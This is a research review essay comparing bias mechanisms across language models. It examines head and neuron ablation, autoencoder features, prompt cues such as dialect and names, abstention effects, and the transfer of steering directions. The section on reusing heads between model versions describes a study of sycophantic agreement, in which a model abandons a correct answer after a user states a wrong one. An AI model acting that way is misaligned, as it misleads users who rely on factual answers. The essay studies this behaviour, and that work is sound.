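OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B are the clearest case in this literature of models that give similar answers but differ internally. Removing 11 heads reduced OLMo's correct answers on 50 concept-level texts from 47 to 8, but Llama's only from 50 to 48. That difference is too large to be sampling error. General damage doesn't explain it either, since removing 11 random heads lowered OLMo's score by 7 points and Llama's by 4. Model size is also an unlikely explanation, because OLMo-2-7B is almost as large as Llama and lost 64 points.

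With 50 texts, each answer changes the score by 2 percentage points, so the smaller effects are much less certain. OLMo-2-13B's 4-point drop in the token experiment amounts to two answers. The texts are also easier than those in the wider test, where Llama got only 51.2% right when a second person was present, so the two models may not match on other prompts.

The token-level results are harder to interpret. Trinley and colleagues describe this route as spread over many heads, but in Qwen a single head accounts for a 44-point change. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 72 heads produced a 36-point drop, but removing 72 random heads produced a 22-point drop, so most of the effect could be general damage. Two of the changes listed in the published table also don't match the scores. The table lists Llama's change as +0.40, although 0.76 − 0.48 is 0.28, and OLMo-2-7B's as −0.36, although 0.08 − 0.34 is −0.26.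 These discrepancies don't affect the direction of either change.

The rises in Qwen and Llama could mean, as the paper interprets them, that the two routes compete, so removing the heads behind a recency error lets binding give the right answer. However, in the paper's example of a token-level text, the technician's own pronoun comes last, so recency would already be correct, but the listed target is the customer's pronoun. If "accuracy" counts that target, a rise would mean more errors. The opposite signs are still evidence that the models respond differently, but what the removed heads were doing remains uncertain.

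### Spare heads and unequal doses

Trinley and colleagues interpret Llama's small loss as a sign that concept copying is spread across many heads. It could also mean that Llama has heads like OLMo's, but other heads compensate when those are ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this kind of compensation between whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it for single heads across model families and sizes, though the repair was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next.

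*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows how much backup heads can hide another head's importance. When completing a sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small gives the right name a raw score 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main heads that supply the name changes this gap by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

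The paper tests for backups by removing the main heads and then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining head has grown. The effect grows for backups and stays near zero for irrelevant heads. Across eight other models from six families, circuits completed with this score did better than circuits completed with random heads, so the test is practical outside GPT-2. Trinley's team removed heads one at a time and in rank order but did not run such a test. If Llama has backups, it could be using the same information as OLMo through similar heads.

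A different list of heads is even weaker evidence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two sub-networks that both solve the Mary-and-John task perfectly, though they share only 4.1% of their combined parts.

The strength of an ablation can also vary between models. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the usual replacement values on one scale. Take two prompts that differ only in the feature of interest. Let a be a component's activity on the current prompt, b its activity on the other prompt, m the midpoint between them and v the replacement value. The dose is

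λ = 2(m − v) / (b − a).

λ is 1 for an intact component, 0 when the intervention removes exactly the difference between the prompts, and −1 when it swaps in the other prompt's value.

The head in the earlier example outputs 11 after words associated with women and 9 after words associated with men. Mean ablation gives it a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives it a dose of −10 on the first prompt and +10 on the second, so it magnifies the gender signal tenfold in both cases but also reverses it in the first. In another model, the corresponding head might output 1 and −1. Zero ablation would then remove the signal, so zeroing the corresponding heads would test different things in the two models. Trinley's team used zero ablation and did not report doses, so a difference of this kind could explain part of the contrast between OLMo and Llama.

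Ahmad and colleagues also offer a different explanation of self-repair. In four models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, they found that one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on judging statements true or false. When they varied the dose on those neurons, 68 of the 81 later directions they measured changed their contribution to the answer roughly linearly for doses between −1 and 1. Of these 68, 52 opposed the main neurons even in the intact model. When the main neurons lose their signal, that opposition fades, which can look as though a dormant backup has switched on.

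Normalisation also complicates ablation results, because a transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size before converting it into word scores. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the division magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured to this effect. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been supporting that word. Rescaling at the last step can't change which of three pronouns ranks first, but it can change a bias score based on probabilities.

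### Two autoencoders for one Llama

The clearest evidence that the measuring tool can cause a difference in results comes from two sets of sparse autoencoders for the same model. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions about six social categories, such as age and disability, in four languages.

In all three models, simple classifiers worked best in the middle layers at telling texts with the factual answer from texts with the stereotyped answer, while each layer's estimated influence on the answer peaked at the final layer. The two points were 53% of the network's depth apart in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. The late peak is weak evidence of a shared bias mechanism, because a model computes its answer from the final layer's state and influence tends to build up towards that layer whatever the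 task.

The team then ablated single autoencoder features and measured the change in bias on a separate multilingual benchmark. They used existing sets of autoencoders, including two that other developers had trained on Llama-3.1-8B.

| | Llama-Scope | Llama-Multi |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | English, 0.8 billion tokens | Multilingual, 5.77 billion tokens |
| Features active at once, of 32,768 | 50 | About 10,827 |
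| Average change in bias | −0.0553 | +0.0002 |
| Share of tests in which bias fell | 62.5% | 43.4% |
| Largest reduction | −1.005 | −0.052 |

A researcher who used only Llama-Scope would report that these features contribute to Llama's bias, while one who used only Llama-Multi would find almost no effect, even though both studied the same model weights. The average was −0.0156 for Gemma's autoencoders and −0.0008 for Qwen's, so the two results for Llama differ more than the results for any two different models.

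Sparsity probably explains some of this. Removing one feature loses much of the model's state when only 50 features describe it, but very little when a third of all features are active. Qwen's autoencoders are even denser, with about 82% of features active. The suites also differ in training data and other settings, so no single factor accounts for the gap.

The intervention may add to the difference. It passes the residual stream through the autoencoder, sets one feature to zero and gives the model the reconstruction, which never matches the original exactly. If the baseline is the untouched model, every measured change combines the effects of the reconstruction and the missing feature. Subtracting the result of a run that uses the reconstruction with every feature intact would separate the two.

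Even retraining an autoencoder with another random seed can change which features a researcher finds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the overlap between seeds fell as the number of features grew, and was much lower for autoencoders trained on Llama 8B than on smaller models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the signal relevant to predictions. Features that did not recur had little effect individually, but they often reflected a small group of directions that did recur. Comparing such groups between models should therefore be more reliable than comparing single features.

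In all four suites in the multilingual study, between 6% and 18% of features had a similar effect in every language tested, and none had a similar effect across every social category. The criterion for similarity divides an effect's spread by its average size, so noise can make a small effect look specific to particular languages or categories. The direction of effects was less consistent across suites. Ablating disability features increased measured bias by 0.280 with Llama-Scope and reduced it by 0.090 with Gemma's autoencoders.

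### Zeroing a head or removing part of its output

The same problem arises with attention heads. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, selected the 20 most bias-sensitive heads in each of four small models and tested two interventions. One set the heads' outputs to zero. The other removed only the four directions in each head's output that changed most when "he" and "she" were swapped. The two interventions used slightly different rankings to select heads, but at least 15 of the 20 heads were the same. The gap below is the average difference, multiplied by 100, between the probabilities a model gives to the two pronouns in otherwise identical sentences. The last two columns show the change in how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

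| Model | Original gap | Gap after zeroing | Gap after removing directions | Text prediction error, zeroing | Text prediction error, removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | +11% | −1% |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | +86% | +7% |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | +35% | +6% |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | +147% | +7% |

Zeroing the biased heads barely affects BERT's handling of ordinary language but severely damages DistilGPT-2's. Removing only the selected directions does little damage in any of the four models, so the apparent difference between the models arose mostly because zeroing also removed everything else the heads did.

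The gap also shrinks if a model assigns less probability to both pronouns. If the probabilities fell from 60% and 40% to 6% and 4%, the gap would fall from 20 percentage points to 2, but the ratio between them would stay the same. DistilBERT's very small gap after zeroing may partly result from such a drop in both probabilities.

### A shared choice and different top heads

*Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues, 2026) appears to give a direct example of the same bias having different mechanisms in different models. The team gave six Llama and Qwen models 50 dilemmas about a self-driving car that can save either a group of criminals or another group, such as women. DeepSeek had developed two of the models by distillation, which means training them on reasoning written by a much larger model. The team ablated selected heads and reported the one with the largest effect.

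| Model | Probability of the criminal option | Top head | Effect of ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 87.3% | Layer 20, head 4 | 1.8 points |
| Qwen, 4B | 100% | Layer 12, head 18 | 0.3 points |
| Llama, 8B | 0.8% | Layer 8, head 7 | 0.2 points |
| Qwen, 7B | 16.4% | Layer 20, head 24 | 1.6 points |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 58.6% | Layer 30, head 29 | 1.4 points |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 95.7% | Layer 6, head 11 | 0.4 points |

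The two smallest models strongly favour the criminal option and have different top heads. But ablating the top head removes only about 2% of that option's probability in Llama and almost none in Qwen. The choice is mostly produced outside these heads, so comparing them can't establish whether the two models produce it in different ways. With effects this small, a different head could easily rank first on another 50 dilemmas.

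The shared behaviour may not be a bias against criminals. In the published example, saving the criminals is "Choice 0" and saving the women is "Choice 1", and the formula for the distilled models also treats "0" as the criminal option. If the order never changed, a model that favoured "0", or whichever option came first, would produce the same result. The example also asks whom the car should save, so choosing the criminals would spare them, but the paper counts a high probability for that option as prejudice against them.

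Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that distillation brought back a bias that the ordinary 7–8B models had lost, and that it moved Llama's most important head from layer 8 to layer 30. The probabilities differ greatly, but the team rescaled them only for the distilled models. DeepSeek also built those models from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and a mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5 7B, not from the instruction-tuned versions in the comparison. The reported move from layer 8 to layer 30 is therefore a difference between two separately post-trained models, and it depends on heads whose removal shifts the probability by 0.2 and 1.4 points.

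### Bias neurons in three multilingual models

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* found much larger effects by ablating hundreds of neurons at once. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and selected neurons in two ways. The entropy method picks neurons that become active mainly for one type of stereotyped text. The gradient method raises a neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adds up the effect on the gap between a stereotyped answer and its alternative.

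| Model | Original bias | Entropy neurons off | Gradient neurons off | General accuracy, gradient neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

The gradient method reduced bias more than the entropy method in all three models, but the two methods could move an individual bias score in opposite directions. For Llama in German, switching off the entropy neurons raised the score from 0.21 to 0.30, while switching off the gradient neurons lowered it to −0.01.

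General damage could explain part of Llama's large fall. The test asks questions whose correct answer is "unknown", and the score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1),

where the share leaves out "unknown" answers. A model guessing at random would name the stereotyped person half the time and score exactly 0. Llama lost 10 points of general accuracy, so some of its apparent improvement may be a move towards guessing. The score also covers only the 150 stereotypes on which each model was most biased to begin with. Extreme scores tend to become less extreme after any disturbance, so switching off an equal number of random neurons would have been a useful comparison.

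The paper infers that bias and general ability are most closely linked in Llama and least in Olmo. But the intervention also changed Llama's bias four times as much as Olmo's. To compare the loss of general ability fairly, the team would have to adjust the number of neurons targeted until bias fell by the same amount in each model.

In all three models, the gradient neurons were concentrated near the output, and English and Chinese shared a relatively large proportion of the neurons selected for each language (30.6% in Llama, 20.6% in Gemma and 16.8% in Olmo). In Olmo 3, the neurons' distribution across layers barely changed over eight post-training checkpoints, which fits Yahia and colleagues' tracing results for smaller models.

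The paper's claim that gender, nationality and social class are central to bias in general holds less consistently across models. The paper bases this claim on how many neurons each type of bias shares with the others, but religion shares the most in Olmo, and gender shares the fewest in Gemma.

### Sorting the findings

A finding counts as recurring here if it has the same direction in every model tested, and as differing between models if the gap is too large to be sampling error. The remaining findings could result from how the researchers measured them.

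| Finding | Assessment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recency is separate from binding and stereotype | Recurred in six models | Same pattern when the team tested the learned axes on the other sets |
| Stereotypes are easiest to detect in middle layers | Recurred in three models | Same classifiers and texts, though the profile may not be specific to bias |
| Gradient-selected bias neurons cluster near the output | Recurred in three models | Same selection method, which may favour neurons close to the output |
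| Effect of removing concept-copying heads | Differed | 39 answers out of 50 lost in OLMo-2-1B, two in Llama |
| Effect of removing token-copying heads | Differed in direction | Large changes, but an unclear accuracy measure |
| Contribution of binding to pronoun choice | Undecided | Changes no larger than the fitting error |
| Strength of single bias features | Undecided | Two autoencoder suites disagree about one model |
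| Link between bias neurons and general ability | Undecided | Unequal reductions in bias |
| Top head for the criminal option | Undecided | Tiny effects and a fixed answer code |

The findings that recur across models are broad. Two of them concern rough depth, and only the separation of recency from the other routes is much evidence of what information a model uses. The models differ clearly in how much they lose when researchers remove a chosen set of heads, but backups and unequal doses distort this measurement more than any other. OLMo and Llama may therefore choose the pronoun from the same information even though they respond differently to losing those heads. Repeating the experiment with matched doses and testing Llama's remaining heads for backups would help to show whether they do.

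## Evidence from prompts and outputs alone

Matching ablation doses and searching for backup heads both require a model's weights, which most outside auditors of commercial models don't have. These auditors can use only cue ablation, which can help show what information a model uses but not which internal parts carry it.

### Hiding the name of a news outlet

Cue ablation works best when a researcher can remove the cue and leave everything else in the prompt unchanged. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, could do this with the names of news outlets. For each of 3,855 news events, they gave twelve models three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. They showed the outlets' names, hid them, or swapped them between articles.

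Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. The skew was weaker when the outlets' names were hidden, and right-leaning articles did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The articles hadn't changed, so the models must have been using the names. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes increased the skew.

A similar skew can appear without names. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pick the best 10 of 100 social media posts, showing them only the text. On Twitter/X, all three chose left-leaning authors more often than those authors' share of the posts would predict. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict which posts the models would pick. Polarisation, topic and toxicity mattered most to its predictions, and the author's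 politics added almost nothing. They conclude that the skew arises indirectly, through content.

The skew must have come from the text, because the models saw nothing else. But they could still have inferred an author's politics from the text of a post. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they aren't a matched pair like the invented models A and B. They do show that two audits can both report a left-leaning skew when the cue behind one was absent from the other.

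### One group, four kinds of cue

Race and gender are harder to isolate than a news outlet, because most natural ways to signal them also change something else in the text. Tonneau and colleagues compared four kinds of signal in the largest study of this problem, with 14.8 million prompts. They started from 501 questions in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone's conduct is illegal. The right answers don't depend on the user's race or gender.

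The first kind of cue was an explicit note, such as "User is a Black male". The second was a first name from one of three published lists. The third was an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real user from the group, from one of two datasets. For the fourth, GPT-5 nano rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A native speaker checked all 546 translated pieces and corrected two. The baseline for dialect was the original question in standard English with no cue.

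The team tested LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B and GPT-5.2. In a separate run, they asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts, with "Unknown" as an option. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue signalled a Black user, and how much each cue changed the text's US school grade level (a measure based on word and sentence length).

| Cue | Change in grade level | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
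|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit note | +1.6 | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | −0.7 | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | +1.1 to +1.3 | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | +4.5 to +5.1 | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

OLMo-2 had the largest dialect disparities of the three models, despite the 0% in the table. It recommended salaries 8% lower for questions in AAVE than for the same questions in standard English. On the two yes/no tasks, it answered "yes" 4% and 8% more often. Tonneau and colleagues take this as evidence that a cue can affect behaviour through linguistic form, without any measurable inference about race. LLaMA and GPT-5.2 sometimes infer race from dialect, so a different mechanism could be producing their disparities.

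The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because OLMo-2 also failed to answer "Black" for about a third of the users whom the prompt explicitly described as Black. It answered "White" for nearly every prompt without an explicit note, so the question may not have been sensitive enough to detect a weak inference. A model's answer to a direct question can also differ from what it does in practice. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Mini directly, it seemed to favour sources with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between articles. Tonneau and colleagues warn that the guesses are not direct evidence of a model's internal representations.

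### Inferred race and reading level

They then used regression to estimate how each model's answers varied with the race it had guessed, the race the cue signalled and the grade level of the prompt. The regression compares versions of the same question. The table gives the estimated effects of guessing "Black" rather than "White" and of raising the prompt's grade level by one. For the yes/no tasks, effects are changes in the chance of a "yes", in percentage points.

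| Task | Predictor | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Inferred Black | +5.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Healthcare | One grade higher | −1.2 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Legal | Inferred Black | +4.2 | +4.8 | −0.4 |
| Legal | One grade higher | −2.3 | +3.7 | −0.2 |
| Salary | Inferred Black | +$427 | +$339 | +$1,239 |
| Salary | One grade higher | +$110 | +$400 | −$254 |

All of these are statistically significant except GPT-5.2's two yes/no figures for inferred race. The −0.8 for OLMo-2 appears only in the paper's appendix, and the main text's summary table leaves that cell blank.

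The direction of the associations differs between models. Harder text goes with fewer "yes" answers to legal questions in LLaMA and more in OLMo-2. Harder text also goes with higher salaries in both of those models and lower ones in GPT-5.2. Inferring that a user is Black goes with more medical referrals in LLaMA and slightly fewer in OLMo-2. At face value, the models use the same two properties of the prompt in different ways.

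However, the table can't explain the dialect disparities. Only 14,440 of the 14.8 million prompts, about 0.1%, are in dialect, so the estimates almost entirely describe the other cues. The grade-level figures probably reflect mainly the earlier conversations, which raise the grade level by far the most, make the prompt four to seven times longer, and have a much more positive tone. The apparent effect of reading level could come from having any conversation before the question.

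The predicted salary gap is also much too small. Dialect lowers the grade level by about 0.65, and OLMo-2's estimated salary effect is $400 per grade level, so the predicted drop is about $260. The actual gap was 8%, or $6,400 on a salary of $80,000. On the yes/no tasks, the estimates predict that dialect would make OLMo-2 answer "yes" less often, but it answered "yes" more often.

Tonneau and colleagues also ran the regression on the dialect prompts alone. The sign for grade level changed in seven of the nine combinations of task and model, and harder text was now associated with fewer medical referrals and lower salaries in all three models. This version compares different questions with each other, so the agreement among models may only mean that the harder questions described milder symptoms or lower-paid jobs. The regression gave no estimate for inferred race in OLMo-2, because the model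 almost never predicted "Black".

The evidence is consistent with different mechanisms producing a dialect disparity but doesn't establish them, because a regression only measures what varies together. A direct test would simplify the standard English questions to the reading level of the dialect versions, without adding any dialect, and check whether the salaries OLMo-2 gives still fell. If they didn't, the cause would have to be something else about the dialect, which could still include an inference about race that doesn't appear in OLMo-2's outputs.

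### The choice of cue as a confound

Two audits of the same model can also disagree because they used different cues. For each cue, task and model, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of gender. Compared with the direction that most cues supported in each combination, a study using a single cue would have reached a different conclusion 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

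Some of these reversals are very small. For LLaMA's legal advice, the ratios ran from 0.950 to 1.000, so the cue on the other side of 1 showed essentially no gap. The rule requires that the two intervals not overlap, but not that each exclude 1. Other reversals are clearer, such as the one for OLMo-2's legal advice, where the ratios ran from 0.984 to 1.063.

Results for dialect differed from the majority most often, in six of the nine combinations for race. The team calculated how much each cue shifted the answer to every question, then correlated the shifts. For Black users, the shifts from different name lists correlated at about 0.99, but those from dialect correlated with those from the other cues at only about 0.49. With the cue held fixed, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. The shifts therefore depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signalled.

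In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested six cues on seven models and found that answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. This need not contradict the preceding point, because they correlated the answers themselves rather than the shifts. A software engineer gets a higher recommended salary than a cashier whatever the cue, and differences of that kind push the correlations up.

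Their comparisons between groups agree with the other study. Explicit statements in the user's message produced a significant difference between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute. Names in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) did so in only one, and real conversation histories did so in nine. In seven of those nine, no other cue produced exactly the same differences. On some tasks, the direction of the gap between Black and White users depended on whether the cue was a conversation or an explicit statement.

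This matters for comparisons between models, because if one team tests LLaMA with names and another tests GPT-5.2 with dialect, a difference in their results could come from the cue alone. Using the same cue for both models removes that problem, but the cue may not be equally strong in each. Names from one list led GPT-5.2 to guess "Black" 35.6% of the time, LLaMA 11.2% and OLMo-2 never. If GPT-5.2 showed a larger gap with those names, the reason might be that it is better at recognising them.

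### When models point in opposite directions

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) gave ten models the same two tests of gender bias. In the first, the researchers asked each model to imagine who might have written a childish phrase such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" Two models attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to girls more often than stereotypically feminine phrases to boys, and three did the reverse. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the first two, the difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the control phrases that state the writer's gender.

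These opposite results could come from very similar mechanisms, with Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.6 using the phrases in the same way and differing only in which gender they default to. Mistral went against the stereotype for 39% of masculine phrases and 16% of feminine ones, while Qwen did so for 0% and 25% (counting a non-binary writer as half). Half the phrases were of each kind, so the writer was a girl in about 62% of Mistral's answers and 38% of Qwen's. All ten models followed the stereotype for most phrases of both kinds.

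In the second test, the models rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each version about 50 times. The table gives average answers for seven of the models.

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
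| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

In this test, every model with a significant gender gap rated violence against a man as more acceptable than violence against a woman. These models differed in the size of the gap and in whether it appeared for abuse, torture or both. The models with no gap gave opposite verdicts on the dilemma itself.

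A scale with fixed ends can produce much of this variety from a single gender preference. Suppose a model's rating is

rating = b + 2m, cut off at 1 and 7,

where m is 1 if the victim is a man and 0 if it is a woman, and b is how acceptable the model finds the violence in general. With b = 4, the ratings are 4 for a woman and 6 for a man. With b = 9 they are both 7, and with b = −3 they are both 1. All three models have the same gender preference, but only one shows it. DeepSeek and Llama 4 Scout may have no gender bias here, or their general verdicts may be hiding it. The formula can't account for everything in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates abusing a woman 5.5 points below torturing a woman but makes no such distinction for men, so it must be responding to the particular combination of woman and abuse.

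Bolzoni and Capraro say they cannot explain why the models diverge, because the training data and safety procedures are secret. They also used most of the models through consumer apps, where hidden instructions from the developer could have affected the answers.

### When models agree

Other studies report that models from different developers share a bias. In *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), four models explained science and mathematics problems to invented Indian and American students. All four gave simpler explanations to low-income students and to those at less prestigious colleges. On Indian entrance-exam problems, GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade level 11.11 for high-income students and 10.68 for low-income ones. The team suggests that such biases come from training practices common across the field, but did not test this.

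Three of the four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-20B) come from OpenAI, so the agreement covers only two developers. Most of the models gave disabled students simpler explanations, but GPT-OSS-20B gave them more complex ones in the Indian tests. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the model's training on mathematical reasoning, but that explanation is untested.

Even where all four models agree, they may use income in different ways. One model might treat low income as a sign of low ability. Another might use everyday examples to make the text relatable, and those examples happen to need shorter words and sentences. Both would write at a lower grade level. Adding the student's test scores to the prompt could help distinguish the two mechanisms, because evidence of high ability should shrink the gap more in the first model than in the second.

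Sometimes the agreement between models is weaker than reported. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked small models which of two first names better fits a sentence. They conclude that all the models favour names that are female, older, more popular and associated with White people. Their estimates, below, support this only for gender and popularity. A positive number means a model is more likely to choose a name with that attribute.

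| Model | Male | Popular | Older | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −0.44 | +0.58 | +0.64 | +0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.49 | +0.18 | +0.32 | +0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.79 | +0.41 | +0.34 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.58 | +0.27 | +0.34 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3 | −0.25 | +0.03 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

The paper gives no margins of error for the smallest figures, so they may not differ from zero. It is also unclear which models they describe, because the abstract mentions six models but the tables list five, and the Llama and Gemma versions in the list of models don't match those in the results. Every model's strongest preference was for whichever name came first, by odds of between 2.5 and 22 to 1.

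Models can also easily agree on a direction by chance. If five models each leaned one way or the other at random, all five would agree on a given attribute one time in 16. Agreement on a long ranking is much less likely to be a coincidence. Khan and colleagues had models choose between identical stories under the names of 20 news outlets, and the models with strong preferences ranked the outlets in similar orders. The team attributes this to overlap in the models' training data.

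Even a shared ranking doesn't show which property of an outlet the models respond to, because reputation, audience size and political leaning could all produce similar orders. One simple explanation, how often an outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large training collections, did not account for the rankings. Shared pre-training doesn't guarantee shared preferences. Two models built from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, one post-trained by Meta and the other by DeepSeek, had markedly different preferences.

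### Agreement through not answering

Two models can also look alike because both decline to answer. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on more than a million prompts. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly makes models abstain more often and barely changes their internal representations.

One of their measures is the bias score used in the multilingual study of bias neurons. It depends on how often a model gives an answer other than "unknown" and how far those answers lean towards the stereotype. Suppose one model gives such an answer to only 10% of the questions but always chooses the stereotype when it does. Its score is 0.10 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.10. A second model never answers "unknown" and chooses the stereotype 55% of the time, so its score is 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.10. The scores match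 even though the first model has a strong stereotype that it rarely expresses and the second has a weak one that it always expresses.

Jeong and colleagues report that an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 and a GPT-4 model had nearly identical bias profiles, although the GPT-4 model abstained more than 40% of the time and Gemma less than 25%. GPT-4o Mini often abstained when it could, but its answers leaned towards women on a second benchmark that forces a choice between two people. The second benchmark also uses different questions, so the option to abstain may not be the only reason for the difference. Asking the same questions with and without an "unknown" option would isolate the effect of that option.

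Abstaining more often can even raise a model's score. Tuning Llama 3.2 3B led it to replace many of its biased answers with "unknown", but its average score on these questions rose from 11.95 to 15.71 on a scale of −100 to 100. It disproportionately replaced answers that went against the stereotype, so the remaining answers leaned further towards it. Tuning Llama 3.1 8B instead cut its score from 18.59 to 1.38.

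The team needed the weights of open models to test the claim about internal representations. Corresponding layers of the base and tuned versions had similarity scores above 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores fit Yahia and colleagues' results on post-training, but they are weak evidence on their own because untrained networks can also score highly on such measures.

Jeong and colleagues suggest using bias profiles to detect when one commercial model secretly derives from another. This is risky because they also found that tuning pushes separately developed models towards the same tendency to abstain. Elsewhere they are careful about causes, attributing differences between a base model and its tuned version to tuning but treating comparisons between developers as purely descriptive.

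## Whether a correction found in one model works in another

Anyone with a model's weights can try to correct a bias as well as measure it. If a correction removes the bias in one model and then in another, the two may produce the bias through the same mechanism. The strength of this evidence depends on what the researcher carries over from the first model to the second.

A researcher might reuse the exact component, for example by switching off head 7 of layer 8 in both models. They might instead reuse a direction in the residual stream. Adding such a direction to a model's activity, or removing it, while the model runs is called steering. Or they might reuse only the procedure, searching the second model from scratch and correcting whatever heads or directions they find.

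### Reusing the same heads

Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily in separately trained networks, so reusing a component makes sense mainly between versions of one model. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. It fits the definition of bias, since a user's opinion should not change a factual answer.

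The study used science questions that the model answered correctly unless the prompt included a wrong opinion, and patched each attention head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. Early heads carried the opinion to the end of the prompt, and later heads retrieved the answer. Of the ten strongest heads in each group, the base and post-trained models shared seven early heads and nine late heads, so a list of heads from one version would mostly apply to the other.

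The early heads mattered more after post-training. On a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer, the ten strongest in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Choosing the heads that were strongest in the post-trained model exaggerates this gap, but across all early heads the effects were still about a third larger after post-training.

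### Translating a direction

Two separately trained networks also use different coordinates for their streams, so a direction from one needs translating before it means anything in the other. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) does this from a small model to a larger one in the same family. It learns a linear map between their activations and translates a steering direction v as

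translated direction = A·v + p,

where A is a matrix and p a fixed offset. If v is the difference between two average activations, the offset should cancel out, so A·v alone would be the more natural translation.

Most of the evidence that corrections can be translated between models comes from related models and from behaviours other than social bias. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) moved a steering matrix from GPT-2 large to models with between 124 million and 6 billion parameters. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved directions, including some that reduce toxic text, between models in the same family (Llama 3 or GPT-2). In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), directions translated by the best method scored 5.6 points lower on a measure of steering quality than directions found in the target model itself, and those translated by ordinary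 linear regression scored lower still.

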